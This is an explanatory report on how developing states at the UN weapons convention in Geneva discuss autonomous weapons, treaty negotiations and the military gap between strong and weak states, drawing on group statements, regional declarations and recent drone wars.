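# Global South states on autonomous weapons and military inequality at the UN weapons convention in Geneva

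## The weapons convention, its expert group and the states that argue there

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty under which states ban or restrict weapons that injure excessively or strike soldiers and civilians alike. Since 2014 its members have met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. They have done most of this work in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which in September 2026 agreed on a first set of building blocks for possible rules. Many of the states pressing for a treaty are developing countries. Part of their case is that they expect autonomous weapons to widen the military gap between strong and weak states.

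### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The Harpy, an Israeli munition from the 1990s, is a clear example of a weapon that attacks without a person approving the specific target. Its crew launches it toward an area where enemy radars may be operating, and may not know of any particular radar there. It circles the area, and if it detects a signal that matches its stored library, it dives on the transmitter and explodes. Automation in air defence goes back further. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes SAGE, an American network of the late 1950s that turned radar data into tracks of approaching aircraft and could later send updates directly to the weapons, without a person in between.

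The states in Geneva talked for twelve years without an agreed definition. What they adopted in 2026 is a working characterization, in paragraph 25 of the GGE's report. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari takes its wording apart. The paragraph covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together", provided that it can identify, select and engage a target in a way that causes death, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The condition about loss of life is absent from the opening sentence of a draft from the previous December, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025). (LAWS, for "lethal autonomous weapons systems", is the usual term in CCW documents.)

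The scope of paragraph 25 depends largely on the word "capable". Hours before the adoption, the GGE's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put his reading of the paragraph on record. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that the test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended, and that the group had considered wording based on purpose but had not adopted it. Shooting down an incoming missile kills nobody, but on the Chair's reading a ship's gun that does this would still seem to fall under paragraph 25 if it could also fire, unaided, on a crewed aircraft.

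A munition sent against a column of tanks is harder to classify. Suppose officers spot the column, decide to attack it and launch a munition that selects which vehicles to hit. Paragraph 25 treats a "specific group of targets" separately, and in den Bosch explained the phrase as a grouping, such as a particular formation, that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined. The munition therefore appears to fall outside the characterization. If the officers had told the same munition to attack any tank in the district, it would fall inside, because it would be choosing within a class. Since the test is capability, one could argue that a munition able to attack any tank in a district is an autonomous weapon even when its owners send it against a specific column. The Chair asked states to read the paragraph's sentences together, but this does not settle the question.

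Sari also sees a difficulty in networks. Earlier drafts required the parts of a weapon system to be functionally integrated, while the adopted text requires only that they operate together. In a modern network, the sensor that finds a target, the software that checks it and the launcher that fires may change from one strike to the next, so nobody can say in advance which parts make up "the weapon". SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, noted that the draft characterization would not cover decision-support systems, which recommend targets to a human who then decides. Israel has reportedly used such systems in Gaza.

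### How the convention works

The CCW is a framework treaty. Its main text sets the general rules for joining, meeting and amending, and five protocols contain the restrictions on weapons. They cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. A state that joins, called a High Contracting Party, must accept at least two protocols and is bound only by those it accepts. A protocol on autonomous weapons would be the sixth, and a party could decline to ratify it and remain in the CCW.

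The convention has 128 High Contracting Parties, and four other states have signed but not ratified it. The parties include every major military power, among them China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States. The Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* describes this as an important distinction from some other weapons treaties. The parties meet every year, and about every five years they hold a review conference, which examines the treaty as a whole and can take up new protocols. Expert groups such as the GGE prepare material for these meetings, but their reports create no obligations.

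Decisions pass by consensus, which in the CCW means that no High Contracting Party objects. The chair describes a proposal, asks whether the meeting agrees, and announces a decision without a vote if no delegation speaks against it. Between meetings, the parties can use a written procedure, in which a proposal passes if no party objects by a deadline. They endorsed the Swiss ambassador as president of their next review conference this way in June 2026, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026), a transcript of the preparatory meeting that September. A delegation can also set conditions for not objecting. At the September meeting, Russia accepted the rules of procedure on condition that non-governmental organisations make no accusations against states, and warned that otherwise the decision would be void.

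Under the consensus rule, Sierra Leone can formally block a decision as easily as the United States can. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), 76 states supported opening treaty negotiations by September 2026, and 70 of them were High Contracting Parties. Those 70 made up 55 per cent of the membership, but a majority cannot carry a decision under the rule.

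### From informal meetings to a set of elements

The parties agreed in 2013 to hold informal expert meetings, which took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At the end of 2016 a review conference created the GGE, which began work the following year. Its "governmental experts" are delegations of diplomats, military officers and lawyers who speak for their states. The group is not permanent, and the parties must negotiate each renewal of its mandate, which they grant by consensus for a year or a few years at a time.

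The expert group's early mandates were for discussion. In November 2017 the convention's parties agreed on a mandate for two weeks of meetings the following spring and summer, according to the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law (IHL, the law that governs conduct in war) applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use. The review conference of December 2021 renewed the group's work for 2022. In May 2023 the group concluded that states must comply with their international obligations throughout such a weapon's life cycle, as summarized in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023).

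The mandate of November 2023 went further, requiring the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). An "instrument" may be a treaty or a political declaration, and because the mandate left this open, supporters and opponents of a treaty could accept the same task. In den Bosch condensed the states' proposals into a single "rolling text", which he revised after each round. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that this text was already a sufficient basis for negotiations.

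The group's thirty days of formal meetings, spread over three years, were due to end on Friday 4 September 2026. That evening the chair, Robert in den Bosch, suspended the session and "stopped the clock", a diplomatic practice that lets a meeting continue past its deadline. The group reached agreement in the early hours of 5 September, so documents and news reports give different dates.

The elements have two tiers. The first prohibits states from using systems that cannot comply with international humanitarian law (IHL). The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), about the July draft, singles out one of the prohibitions in this tier, on using a system whose effects in an attack the user cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. Using a weapon that wandered through a city attacking whatever resembled a truck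 would violate this prohibition.

The second tier regulates everything else, mainly by requiring human judgement and control. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the session, describes the requirements in paragraph 36 of the draft that delegations took into the last week. A responsible chain of command had to be able to assess whether an attack was lawful. Users had to limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. Only a human could change the target or the mission, and someone had to be able to switch the weapon off. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, in den Bosch said when he presented the adopted version a week later that it still specified how humans exercise control. It also contains measures to reduce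 risk over a weapon's life cycle and measures on responsibility.

On the last night of the talks, according to Human Rights Watch, Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The changes removed ethical considerations, references to design and development, and the requirements that a system be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The July draft also lacked two additions the ICRC had wanted, which would have gone beyond existing law: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Austria, which wants a treaty, told the preparatory meeting in September that the outcome was well below its expectations but still a solid basis for negotiation.

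The elements are not binding. Turkey joined the consensus on the stated understanding that "must" in the text only repeats duties a state already has, that the work should not become the basis for a treaty, and that nobody has to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. The report recommends that the review conference endorse the elements and decide, again by consensus, how the work should continue. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that in November 2026 the conference told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", after Russia had refused the word "negotiate".

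### The groups and their members

"Global South" is shorthand for the developing states of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean, not the name of an organisation that speaks in Geneva. These states speak there individually, in coalitions formed around a single statement, or through standing groups with overlapping memberships.

The largest is the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM), a group of about 120 mostly developing states that grew out of many countries' refusal to join either Cold War bloc. Uganda has chaired it since January 2024. Indonesia coordinates the movement's disarmament positions in New York but has not joined the CCW, so other members have taken that role in Geneva. Venezuela, for example, submitted the movement's 2018 paper on autonomous weapons. The CCW rotates its offices among groups of states, including NAM. A NAM country was due to preside over the 2026 review conference,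 but the movement could not present a candidate, and the Western group nominated the Swiss ambassador instead. The chair of the committee dealing with autonomous weapons went to Peru.

The African Group consists of the continent's 54 states, nearly all of which also belong to NAM, and its members take turns as coordinator. Latin American states have no comparable group that speaks for them all on autonomous weapons, and they tend to work through joint statements like the one Brazil delivered in 2025. Some belong to NAM, while Brazil and Mexico are only observers. The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) has fifteen full members, and the fourteen that are sovereign states also belong to NAM. Jamaica can therefore support a CARICOM text, a NAM statement and a wider coalition's paper in the same year, and adding up the signatures on all three would count it three times. West African, Latin American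 and Caribbean states also adopted regional declarations on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024.

Many of these countries are outside the CCW. Only about half of Africa's states have joined. In CARICOM, Antigua and Barbuda, Grenada, Jamaica, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines are parties, but most of the others are not. Egypt, Nigeria, Sudan and Vietnam are the four that signed but never ratified. Non-parties can still take part in discussions. Nigeria spoke in the GGE in support of paragraph 25, according to a United Nations transcript, and Egypt submitted a working paper. But neither counts toward consensus, so neither can block a decision. All of these countries do have a vote in the UN General Assembly.

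The members of these groups also differ militarily. India has nuclear weapons, about 1.5 million active military personnel and one of the world's five largest defence budgets, and it has bought the Harpy. Pakistan, also a nuclear power, measures its forces mainly against India's. Brazil has the largest armed forces in Latin America and an aircraft industry that exports military planes. Cuba relies mostly on ageing Soviet equipment, and Sierra Leone's military has fewer than 10,000 personnel. They also differ on whether to negotiate a treaty. In The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), the Geneva philanthropic group Lex International lists India with the United States, Russia and Israel among the main opponents of treaty negotiations, and names Brazil among the governments leading the effort to start them.

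## What the group statements and regional declarations say about inequality

India belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement, whose CCW parties have repeatedly called for a treaty that India does not want to negotiate. A joint statement contains wording that no member chose to block, including phrases that some governments accepted but would not have written themselves. The exact words therefore matter when people cite these texts as the Global South's view of military inequality. The passages on unequal power between states are short, and the Caribbean and West African declarations devote more space to criminals and insurgents.

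### The technology gap in the Non-Aligned Movement's texts

In August 2022 Venezuela submitted a working paper to the GGE on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement (2022). Most of its twenty paragraphs concern law and human control. The movement's CCW parties want every weapon to stay under direct human supervision at all times, and they doubt that a machine can exercise the judgement that IHL requires, for instance in telling soldiers from civilians. The paper mentions inequality once, in paragraph 18, where the parties ask for a stronger mandate and list seven subjects that the GGE should take into account. Item (f) lists the risk of an arms race in fully autonomous weapons alongside "the technology gap amongst States".

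The paper has nothing more on the subject. The phrase appears in a list, so it does not commit the movement to any claim about how autonomous weapons affect the gap. The parties may believe that such weapons will widen it, or that a gap already exists and makes an arms race more dangerous for states that are behind. They also do not say whether a treaty should slow the leading states or help the others catch up.

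The parties are firmer in paragraph 19, where they reject the idea that a political declaration, a code of conduct or other voluntary measures could replace a legally binding instrument. Although the parties do not make this argument, a state with weak forces has a particular reason to prefer binding rules, since it can do little to punish a stronger state that drops a voluntary pledge.

The complaint about double standards comes from a broader speech that Venezuela's ambassador, Héctor Constant Rosales, delivered for the Non-Aligned Movement (2022) at the annual meeting of CCW parties that November. He said that some of the states that lead in making, using and selling advanced conventional weapons were trying to restrict other countries' access to simpler ones, such as small arms. "We reject such double standards," he said, and he argued that limiting the most sophisticated and destructive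 weapons should come first. His accusation concerns which weapons powerful states choose to regulate. He did not mention autonomous weapons in that passage, although they would presumably count among the sophisticated ones.

Later in the speech he described a "significant imbalance" between industrialised and Non-Aligned countries in the production, possession and trade of conventional weapons, and called on the industrialised states to cut all three. He also affirmed every state's right to make, buy and sell arms for its own defence, and objected to undue restrictions on transfers. Together, these positions would narrow the gap by reducing weapons in industrialised countries while leaving access open to everyone else. But they concern conventional arms in general, and the movement has not worked out how they would apply to autonomous weapons.

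Two years later Uganda repeated nearly all of this word for word. The Non-Aligned Movement (2024) statement still has "2023 Meeting" in its heading and has two paragraphs numbered 22, one about the treaty and one about the arms imbalance. The one substantive change is in how the parties described the mandate. In 2022 they said that a new mandate "must" focus on a binding instrument, taking the seven subjects into account. By 2024 the GGE had its mandate to formulate elements, and the parties said only that it "may" consider those subjects. The repetition makes the technology gap a settled part of the movement's position, but it is weak evidence that members had thought further about it.

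Uganda spoke for the Non-Aligned Movement at the General Assembly's disarmament committee in New York in October 2025. In the movement's *Statement by Delegation of the Republic of Uganda* (2025), the paragraph on autonomous weapons refers to ethical, legal, humanitarian and security questions but does not mention unequal capability. The next paragraph, on military uses of artificial intelligence, mentions a gap "between developed and developing countries". The gap it describes is in access to peaceful AI, not in autonomous weapons, and the movement proposes to close it with training, equipment and shared knowledge.

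### The African Group in Geneva

Namibia addressed the GGE for the African Group on 3 December 2021, according to the speakers' list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2021). Nigeria spoke for the group at that year's review conference eleven days later, as Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Sixth CCW Review Conference* records. The *Communiqué of the Regional Conference* (2024) of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), adopted in Freetown, summarises the group's 2021 statement to the GGE. According to this summary, the group wanted a new binding instrument whose prohibitions and regulations would ensure meaningful human control, which means that a person understands and influences an attack enough to answer for it. The summary does not mention inequality.

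Algeria spoke for the African parties on 31 August 2026, when the GGE's last session opened, and made no claim about inequality. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of that meeting, contains the whole statement. The African group considered the June version of the rolling text mature enough to be a basis for negotiations and asked delegations not to weaken it. It also wanted human judgement to precede and inform control, and insisted that responsibility cannot pass to machines.

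Inequality may have been left out because the chair had just asked delegations to skip general remarks and comment on specific paragraphs. Brazil spoke next, on behalf of 39 parties, more than half of them European, and did not raise inequality either.

One request in Algeria's statement does bear on unequal power. The African parties asked that the rules not constrain "the lawful development, acquisition and use of technologies" that states need for their defence. A country that does not yet have autonomous weapons has an interest in keeping the option to buy them, but a leading arms producer could endorse the same request to protect what it already makes.

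A group may also hold a view that its own statement leaves out, because groups in UN forums often "align" themselves with another group's statement, endorsing it without repeating it. The African Group (2026) aligned itself with the Non-Aligned Movement at the UN Disarmament Commission in April 2026, and CARICOM did so at the General Assembly's disarmament committee in 2023. But both endorsed general statements made in New York, and the movement's 2025 speech there covered autonomous weapons without mentioning the technology gap. Alignment is therefore weak evidence that African or Caribbean states have a developed view of who would gain from these weapons.

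### Three regional conferences

Costa Rica and a local non-governmental organisation, FUNPADEM, convened the first regional conference on autonomous weapons on 23 and 24 February 2023. The resulting communiqué is named after Ribera de Belén, the conference site near San José. According to Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward*, 29 Latin American and Caribbean states took part and 33 issued the communiqué. Officials from 13 other countries, including Russia and the United States, observed.

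The 33 states promised to work together for the "urgent negotiation" of a binding instrument containing both prohibitions and regulations. Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch quote the states' reasons in Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*. The states wanted to keep meaningful human control, prevent the further dehumanisation of warfare, and hold individuals and states accountable for what weapons do. None of the quoted passages concerns unequal power between states.

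Eight days before Belén, the Netherlands issued a call to action at the close of a conference on military AI that it hosted in The Hague with South Korea. According to Just Security, the call warned that states slow to adopt AI might suffer "a military disadvantage", and that adopting it too early might cause inadvertent harm. The Netherlands listed 57 countries as supporters. The call treats military disadvantage partly as a reason to adopt the technology in time, whereas the Belén states asked for limits on it.

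The Belén communiqué contributed to equality among states mainly through who took part. The disarmament organisation Article 36, which campaigns for a treaty, valued it partly because it involved Caribbean states that have no representation in the CCW (*Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty*, 2023). The signatories also recognised that work could proceed in "other multilateral fora". In ICRC's *Regulating autonomous weapons*, the Red Cross's director for the Americas told Caribbean governments that further regional texts had followed within months, including a resolution of the Organization of American States.

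Those governments met in Port of Spain, Trinidad and Tobago, on 5 and 6 September 2023. IMPACS, the Caribbean Community's agency for crime and security, hosted the meeting, working with Trinidad and Tobago's attorney general, the Buddhist organisation Soka Gakkai International and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations. Maritza Chan Valverde, the ambassador to the United Nations for Costa Rica, which had hosted the Belén conference, spoke at the opening.

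The CARICOM Declaration, which the member states adopted on the second day, is more specific about what a treaty should contain. Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference* (2023) quotes its commitment to seek a ban on systems that are unpredictable or uncontrollable and can use force without meaningful human control, a ban on systems that target people, and regulations for other autonomous weapons. The signatories also encouraged work in the General Assembly. In November 2024, the Non-Aligned Movement welcomed Trinidad and Tobago's accession to the CCW.

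Sierra Leone hosted the third conference, in Freetown on 17 and 18 April 2024. Representatives of ECOWAS member states adopted a communiqué committing them to support urgent treaty negotiations, cooperate as a region and consult outside organisations. They also pledged to keep "working towards the emergence of a common regional position", which suggests they did not regard the communiqué as finished ECOWAS policy.

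They took note of the Belén and CARICOM texts by name, and recalled the African Group's 2021 statement and a 2021 resolution of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. They did not cite any Non-Aligned Movement text, and the communiqué does not use the movement's phrase about a technology gap.

The treaty language also has an earlier source. Costa Rica and Sierra Leone were among ten states that had called for a binding instrument and meaningful human control in a joint GGE statement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Momentum towards a new legal framework*. The campaign also took part in the Costa Rican conference and helped to organise the Caribbean one. Similar wording in the three regional texts is therefore partly the work of the same people, and should not count as three regions reaching the same conclusion independently.

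### Inequality in society and the fear of spread

The Freetown communiqué contains the most explicit warning about inequality in any of the regional texts. The representatives say that emerging technologies and artificial intelligence could support economic growth "if equitably developed and shared", but that without equitable development they may "reinforce existing social, political and economic inequalities" and foster prejudice and distrust. They mention weapons only in the next paragraph, so the warning is about technology in general. They do not say whether they mean inequality between countries or within them. "Political" inequality could include the unequal standing of states, but a hiring programme that discriminates against poor applicants would fit the sentence equally well.

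CARICOM's members wrote about inequality between people. They called for attention to "risks of discrimination based on race, ethnicity, nationality, class", and several other characteristics. An armed police system that misidentified Black people more often than others would be an example of this harm, whether in a rich country or a poor one. InDepthNews' *Caribbean Moving Against Killer Robots* also quotes a conference participant's warning that unregulated autonomous weapons could "exacerbate social inequalities" while raising crime and overwhelming countries' resources. The participant was commenting on what attendees had learned, not quoting a document adopted by the conference.

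The West African representatives were much more definite about security. They feared that autonomous weapons would become "increasingly easy to replicate" and would be traded, and that criminal networks, terrorists and other armed groups would use them. They linked this fear to their region's history, in which weak international regulation of the arms trade has worsened armed conflict and terrorism. They added that proliferation could cause arms races and undermine efforts to build peace through economic and political integration. In this account, the region is at risk because armed groups already there could use the weapons. The representatives did not mention an attack by a stronger state.

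Caribbean states described a similar danger in terms of policing. According to the community's own press release (CARICOM, 2023), the Declaration calls for a treaty that considers diversion to armed groups and the consequences for law enforcement and border security. The release also says that wars and humanitarian law have dominated the global debate, and it presents the diversion of weapons to criminals as part of what the Caribbean can add. The choice of a crime agency as host fits this emphasis. An autonomous drone in a gang's hands may be a more immediate threat to a country with a small army and a serious gang problem than one in a great power's arsenal.

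### President Bio's speech and the Freetown text

Sierra Leone's president, Julius Maada Bio, opened the Freetown conference with *Keynote Address* (2024), and his fears about proliferation closely match those in the communiqué adopted the next day. He called the ease of copying and transferring autonomous weapons "alarming" and warned that insurgents, terrorists and criminals could use them to destabilise "legitimate governments and already fragile societies". The communiqué is less specific about the victims, referring to threats to national, regional and global peace.

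Bio also said that countries were racing to build more advanced systems, which could escalate conflicts and destabilise regions. He did not name these countries or predict that the winners would dominate the others. He addressed unequal standing most clearly when he said that West African states should help to shape global norms and "not be mere recipients, targets or beneficiaries of them". The communiqué does not include that remark, and its language about inclusive approaches and common positions is milder.

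The communiqué's warning about social, political and economic inequalities has no equivalent in Bio's speech. He mentioned "equitable access to technology" only as one of the principles guiding Sierra Leone's own development policy.

### How the claims divide

The claims fall into four kinds. "No" in the table means a text contains no such claim about autonomous weapons or AI. The entries for the Belén and CARICOM texts are based on published quotations.

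| Text | Capability gap between states | Wider social or economic inequality | Harm to weaker regions | Spread to criminals and armed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Aligned Movement, August 2022 | Listed as a topic | No | No | No |
| Non-Aligned Movement, November 2022 | Listed as a topic; separate complaint about conventional arms | No; general complaint that arms spending displaces development | No | No |
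| Non-Aligned Movement, November 2024 | As in November 2022 | As in November 2022 | No | No |
| Non-Aligned Movement, October 2025 | No | Gap in access to peaceful AI | No | No |
| African Group, 2021, as summarised by ECOWAS | No | No | No | No |
| African Group, August 2026, in the United Nations transcript | No | No | No | No |
| Belén, February 2023, as quoted by Just Security | No | No | No | No |
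| CARICOM Declaration, September 2023, as quoted by Stop Killer Robots | No | Discrimination between people | Domestic and border security | Yes |
| Freetown, April 2024, by ECOWAS | No | Yes, from technology in general | Yes | Yes |
| Bio's speech, April 2024 | No; arms race only | No | Yes | Yes |

In these statements, the Non-Aligned Movement accuses leading arms producers of hypocrisy about regulation and lists a technology gap among the subjects for discussion. It does not accuse the great powers of using autonomous weapons to entrench their dominance, although people often summarize the developing countries' position that way. A reader can infer that accusation from the two points together, and some delegates may well have meant it. Individual governments have been more direct when speaking for themselves.

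The summary fits the Freetown statement least well. If the West African representatives are right about how easily the technology will spread, great powers would struggle to monopolise it. Small states could acquire it, but so could the insurgents they are fighting. A government might then gain on a stronger neighbour while losing its advantage over armed groups at home.

These fears also call for different remedies. A government worried about the technology gap might want limits on the leading producers, or help in acquiring the technology. One worried about gangs will want tighter control over sales, which is hard to reconcile with the Non-Aligned Movement's objection to restrictions on the arms trade. Caribbean and West African states support both positions. The movement has combined them for small arms. In October 2025 it called on producers to supply only governments and the bodies that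 governments authorise. The same rule for autonomous weapons would preserve a state's right to buy them, but it would not stop an armed group from building its own copies.

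## Do autonomous weapons favour strong states over weak ones?

Governments from the Global South usually make the military argument in parts. The full argument is that only a few states can build the best autonomous weapons, and that these states will use force more readily, mostly against weaker states and their people, because they will risk fewer of their own soldiers. Autonomy would therefore deepen military inequality. Pakistan has come closest to making the whole case. Even if autonomous weapons make force easier to use, the gap may not widen, because weak states may be able to get them too.

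### Who can build these weapons, and who can buy them

India raised the technology gap eight years before the Non-Aligned Movement listed it in its 2022 working paper. In *Statement by Ambassador D.B. Venkatesh Varma* (2014), India's envoy told the CCW parties that he wanted stronger controls on armed conflict "in a manner that does not widen the technology gap amongst states". He also did not want to encourage states to use lethal force just because it promised "lesser casualties to one side". He repeated both points at the April 2015 expert meeting, in *Statement by PR to CD at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts*, but left out the words "to one side".

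Varma's sentence is ambiguous. He may have feared that the weapons would widen the gap, but read literally, the sentence means that controls should not widen it. India has long objected to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it lets five states keep nuclear weapons and denies them to others, so a worry about unequal rules would fit India's past position. By 2024 India had dropped the phrase. In its submission to the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), a collection of governments' views, India warns against stigmatising technologies that could help developing countries.

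Other governments accuse the leading states of wanting to stay ahead. In the same collection, Egypt blamed the GGE's slow progress on the "misguided belief" of some states that they can keep absolute dominance. Egypt presumably expects their lead to erode. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, said that AI must not become a "technological monopoly", according to Arab News' *Pakistan urges UN governance of military AI*. China, one of the few states that could use autonomous weapons to pursue "absolute military superiority and hegemony", opposes doing so.

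Latin American governments seldom argue that autonomous weapons favour strong states over weak ones. Brazil (2023) objected that the treaty banning cluster munitions, which it has not joined, exempts sophisticated versions that only a few advanced arms industries make. But when it called for negotiations on autonomous weapons in September 2026, it did not mention the military balance. Cuba complains that some arms producers obstruct developing countries' purchases of conventional weapons for self-defence. On autonomous weapons, it makes legal arguments. In 2024 it argued that they make it difficult or impossible to assign responsibility for unlawful acts, and Cuba's *Documento de trabajo* (2025) calls for a binding instrument to fill a gap in international law.

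Weaker states do not need the best autonomous weapons if cheaper ones work. Sri Lanka told the United Nations in 2024 that it expected costly arms races because states could acquire the technology with "relative ease". Honduras said it already has "basic autonomous weapons systems" but did not name them.

Ukraine's war against Russia shows how much cheap drones can help a weaker army. In March 2025 Ukraine's defence ministry said it planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones that year, for more than 110 billion hryvnias. That is about $600 per drone. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from lorries it had smuggled into Russia, and attacked bombers at air bases as far away as Siberia. The service said it had hit 41 aircraft, but American officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed about ten of them.

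These were not autonomous weapons in the sense used in Geneva. A pilot flies a first-person-view drone through its camera, and President Volodymyr Zelensky said that each of the 117 had its own pilot. Some Ukrainian drones carry software that takes over for the last few hundred metres if jamming cuts the radio link, but the pilot has already picked the target. Both armies also avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable behind the drone, which keeps the pilot in control to the end. Ukraine is therefore good evidence that cheap precision weapons can help the weaker side, but much poorer evidence about autonomy. Autonomy might help the weaker side further, since a small army can train only so many pilots, but it would free a large army from the same limit.

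Russia has also exploited cheap drones. Ukraine's air force counted 810 in one night in September 2025. Many were versions of the Iranian Shahed, which Russia now builds itself. A Shahed usually flies to coordinates that its crew enters before launch. Common estimates put its cost at $20,000 to $50,000 and that of a Patriot interceptor missile at about $4 million, so a defender who used Patriots would pay at least 80 times as much per shot. In this case, the stronger state's cheap weapon made defence expensive for the weaker one. Ukraine has responded with interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars.

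Buying weapons or parts from abroad also creates dependence. Ukraine assembles most of its drones at home but has relied heavily on Chinese motors, batteries and other parts. In Sudan's civil war, the army has flown Turkish and Iranian drones. It accuses the United Arab Emirates of supplying its opponents, the Rapid Support Forces, but the Emirates deny this. A supplier can stop deliveries or withhold spare parts and software updates. Many states can now buy or assemble useful drones, but far fewer can maintain their supply through a long war without another government's consent. The same will probably be true of autonomous weapons, particularly if they need specialised chips.

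### When one side risks fewer soldiers

Pakistan's *Proposal for an international legal instrument on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2023) gives the fullest account of how these weapons could make war more likely. Pakistan argues that a state that loses few or no soldiers will find it easier to start a war and may also be tempted to strike first. It expects the other side to look for asymmetric ways to hit back, perhaps on another front, and a crisis could then escalate through repeated reprisals.

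In its 2024 submission, Pakistan added that machine speed would leave leaders less time to calm a crisis, particularly in tense regions with "a history of accidental launch incidents". It did not name an incident, but India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan in March 2022. Pakistan seems to be thinking of India at least as much as the great powers. Sri Lanka also expects states to fight more readily when their own soldiers are safer. Sri Lanka (2023) called international security a central issue and complained that the GGE had not discussed it adequately.

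Some governments see the same effect as a benefit. The United Nations' 2024 summary of states' views lists reduced risk to defence personnel among the possible military advantages of autonomy. Any government would prefer to lose fewer soldiers, so the objection has to be that protecting one side's soldiers makes unnecessary wars more likely.

American drone strikes offer some support for the argument that states use force more readily when they risk fewer of their own people. The United States carried out more than 400 strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2018, though the two countries were not at war. It probably would not have sent crewed aircraft or ground troops over the border that often. But people piloted those drones remotely, from well outside the range of anyone they attacked, so making the drones autonomous would save almost no additional American lives. If lower casualties do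 reduce the threshold for force, remote control had already reduced it for this kind of attack.

Autonomy would make more difference where armies still need people near the fighting, for example to clear a trench or hold a town. So far drones have not made that kind of war safe. Ukraine and Russia have used millions of drones and still lost enormous numbers of soldiers, many to drones.

A government may find it easier to send an uncrewed weapon than a crewed one, but it may also find the loss easier to accept without retaliating. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He might have decided differently if a pilot had died.

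The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is difficult to interpret. Asif cited the use of autonomous munitions in it as an example of the danger. Pakistan's military said on the second day that it had shot down 25 Harops, an Israeli munition related to the Harpy. But an operator can watch a Harop's video and approve or abort the attack, so its use does not show that any weapon chose its own target. Both countries also used crewed aircraft and missiles, so they were evidently willing to take large risks without autonomy. They stopped fighting after four days.

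The prospect of retaliation matters as much as the prospect of casualties when a government decides whether to attack. In a separate statement, Pakistan predicted that safer warfare for one side would invite "symmetric and asymmetric responses". A government that expects missiles on its cities will still consider an attack risky, even if none of its soldiers cross the border. The argument that autonomous weapons lower the threshold for war is therefore strongest where the target has little ability to hit back, as is the case for many small states and most civilian populations.

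### Testing weapons on the Global South

At the preparatory meeting of September 2026, the State of Palestine's delegate said that autonomous weapons and other new targeting systems are "developed and tested predominantly on populations of the Global South", including Palestinians, and that companies then market them internationally as "battle-tested", according to the United Nations transcript. Two years earlier, Palestine had told the United Nations that the occupied Palestinian territory was serving as a "laboratory", citing experts it did not name.

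Palestine uses a broader definition of an autonomous weapon than many other states. In 2024 it proposed that a "nominal human input" should not count as human intervention. Its example is a person who presses a button after the system is activated, without considering the legal or moral consequences. If the attack would have gone the same way without that person, Palestine would call the weapon autonomous. Under this definition, a system that recommends targets could be part of an autonomous weapon if its operators approved every recommendation without thinking. Under the GGE's working characterization, it would probably be a decision-support system. Much of the disagreement over whether Israel has used autonomous weapons in Gaza therefore depends on how carefully its officers reviewed targets, which outsiders can rarely check.

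The claim about marketing is easier to support. Israeli manufacturers advertise weapons as combat-proven, and Israel's defence ministry reported record arms exports of $14.8 billion in 2024. That does not prove that buyers placed orders because the weapons had been used in Gaza. More than half of the exports went to Europe, where governments were rearming because of Russia.

The word "predominantly" is harder to defend. Libya is a case in its favour. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces there had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that can attack without a link to its operator, against retreating fighters, though the panel did not establish that the drone had attacked anyone autonomously. But Ukraine has become one of the world's main testing grounds, and in July 2025 its government invited foreign companies to test their weapons there. The weapons tested in Ukraine are used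 mostly against soldiers of the stronger state, Russia. Ukrainians also want these weapons for their own defence, whereas Palestinians in Gaza had no say in what Israel used against them.

Most wars take place in poorer countries, so most weapons of any kind will probably be used there. A list of attacks in Africa or the Middle East therefore cannot by itself show that autonomous weapons have made the world less equal. The victims can still have a legitimate complaint, even if autonomy is not the reason weapons are used mostly in poorer countries.

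### How development costs change the balance

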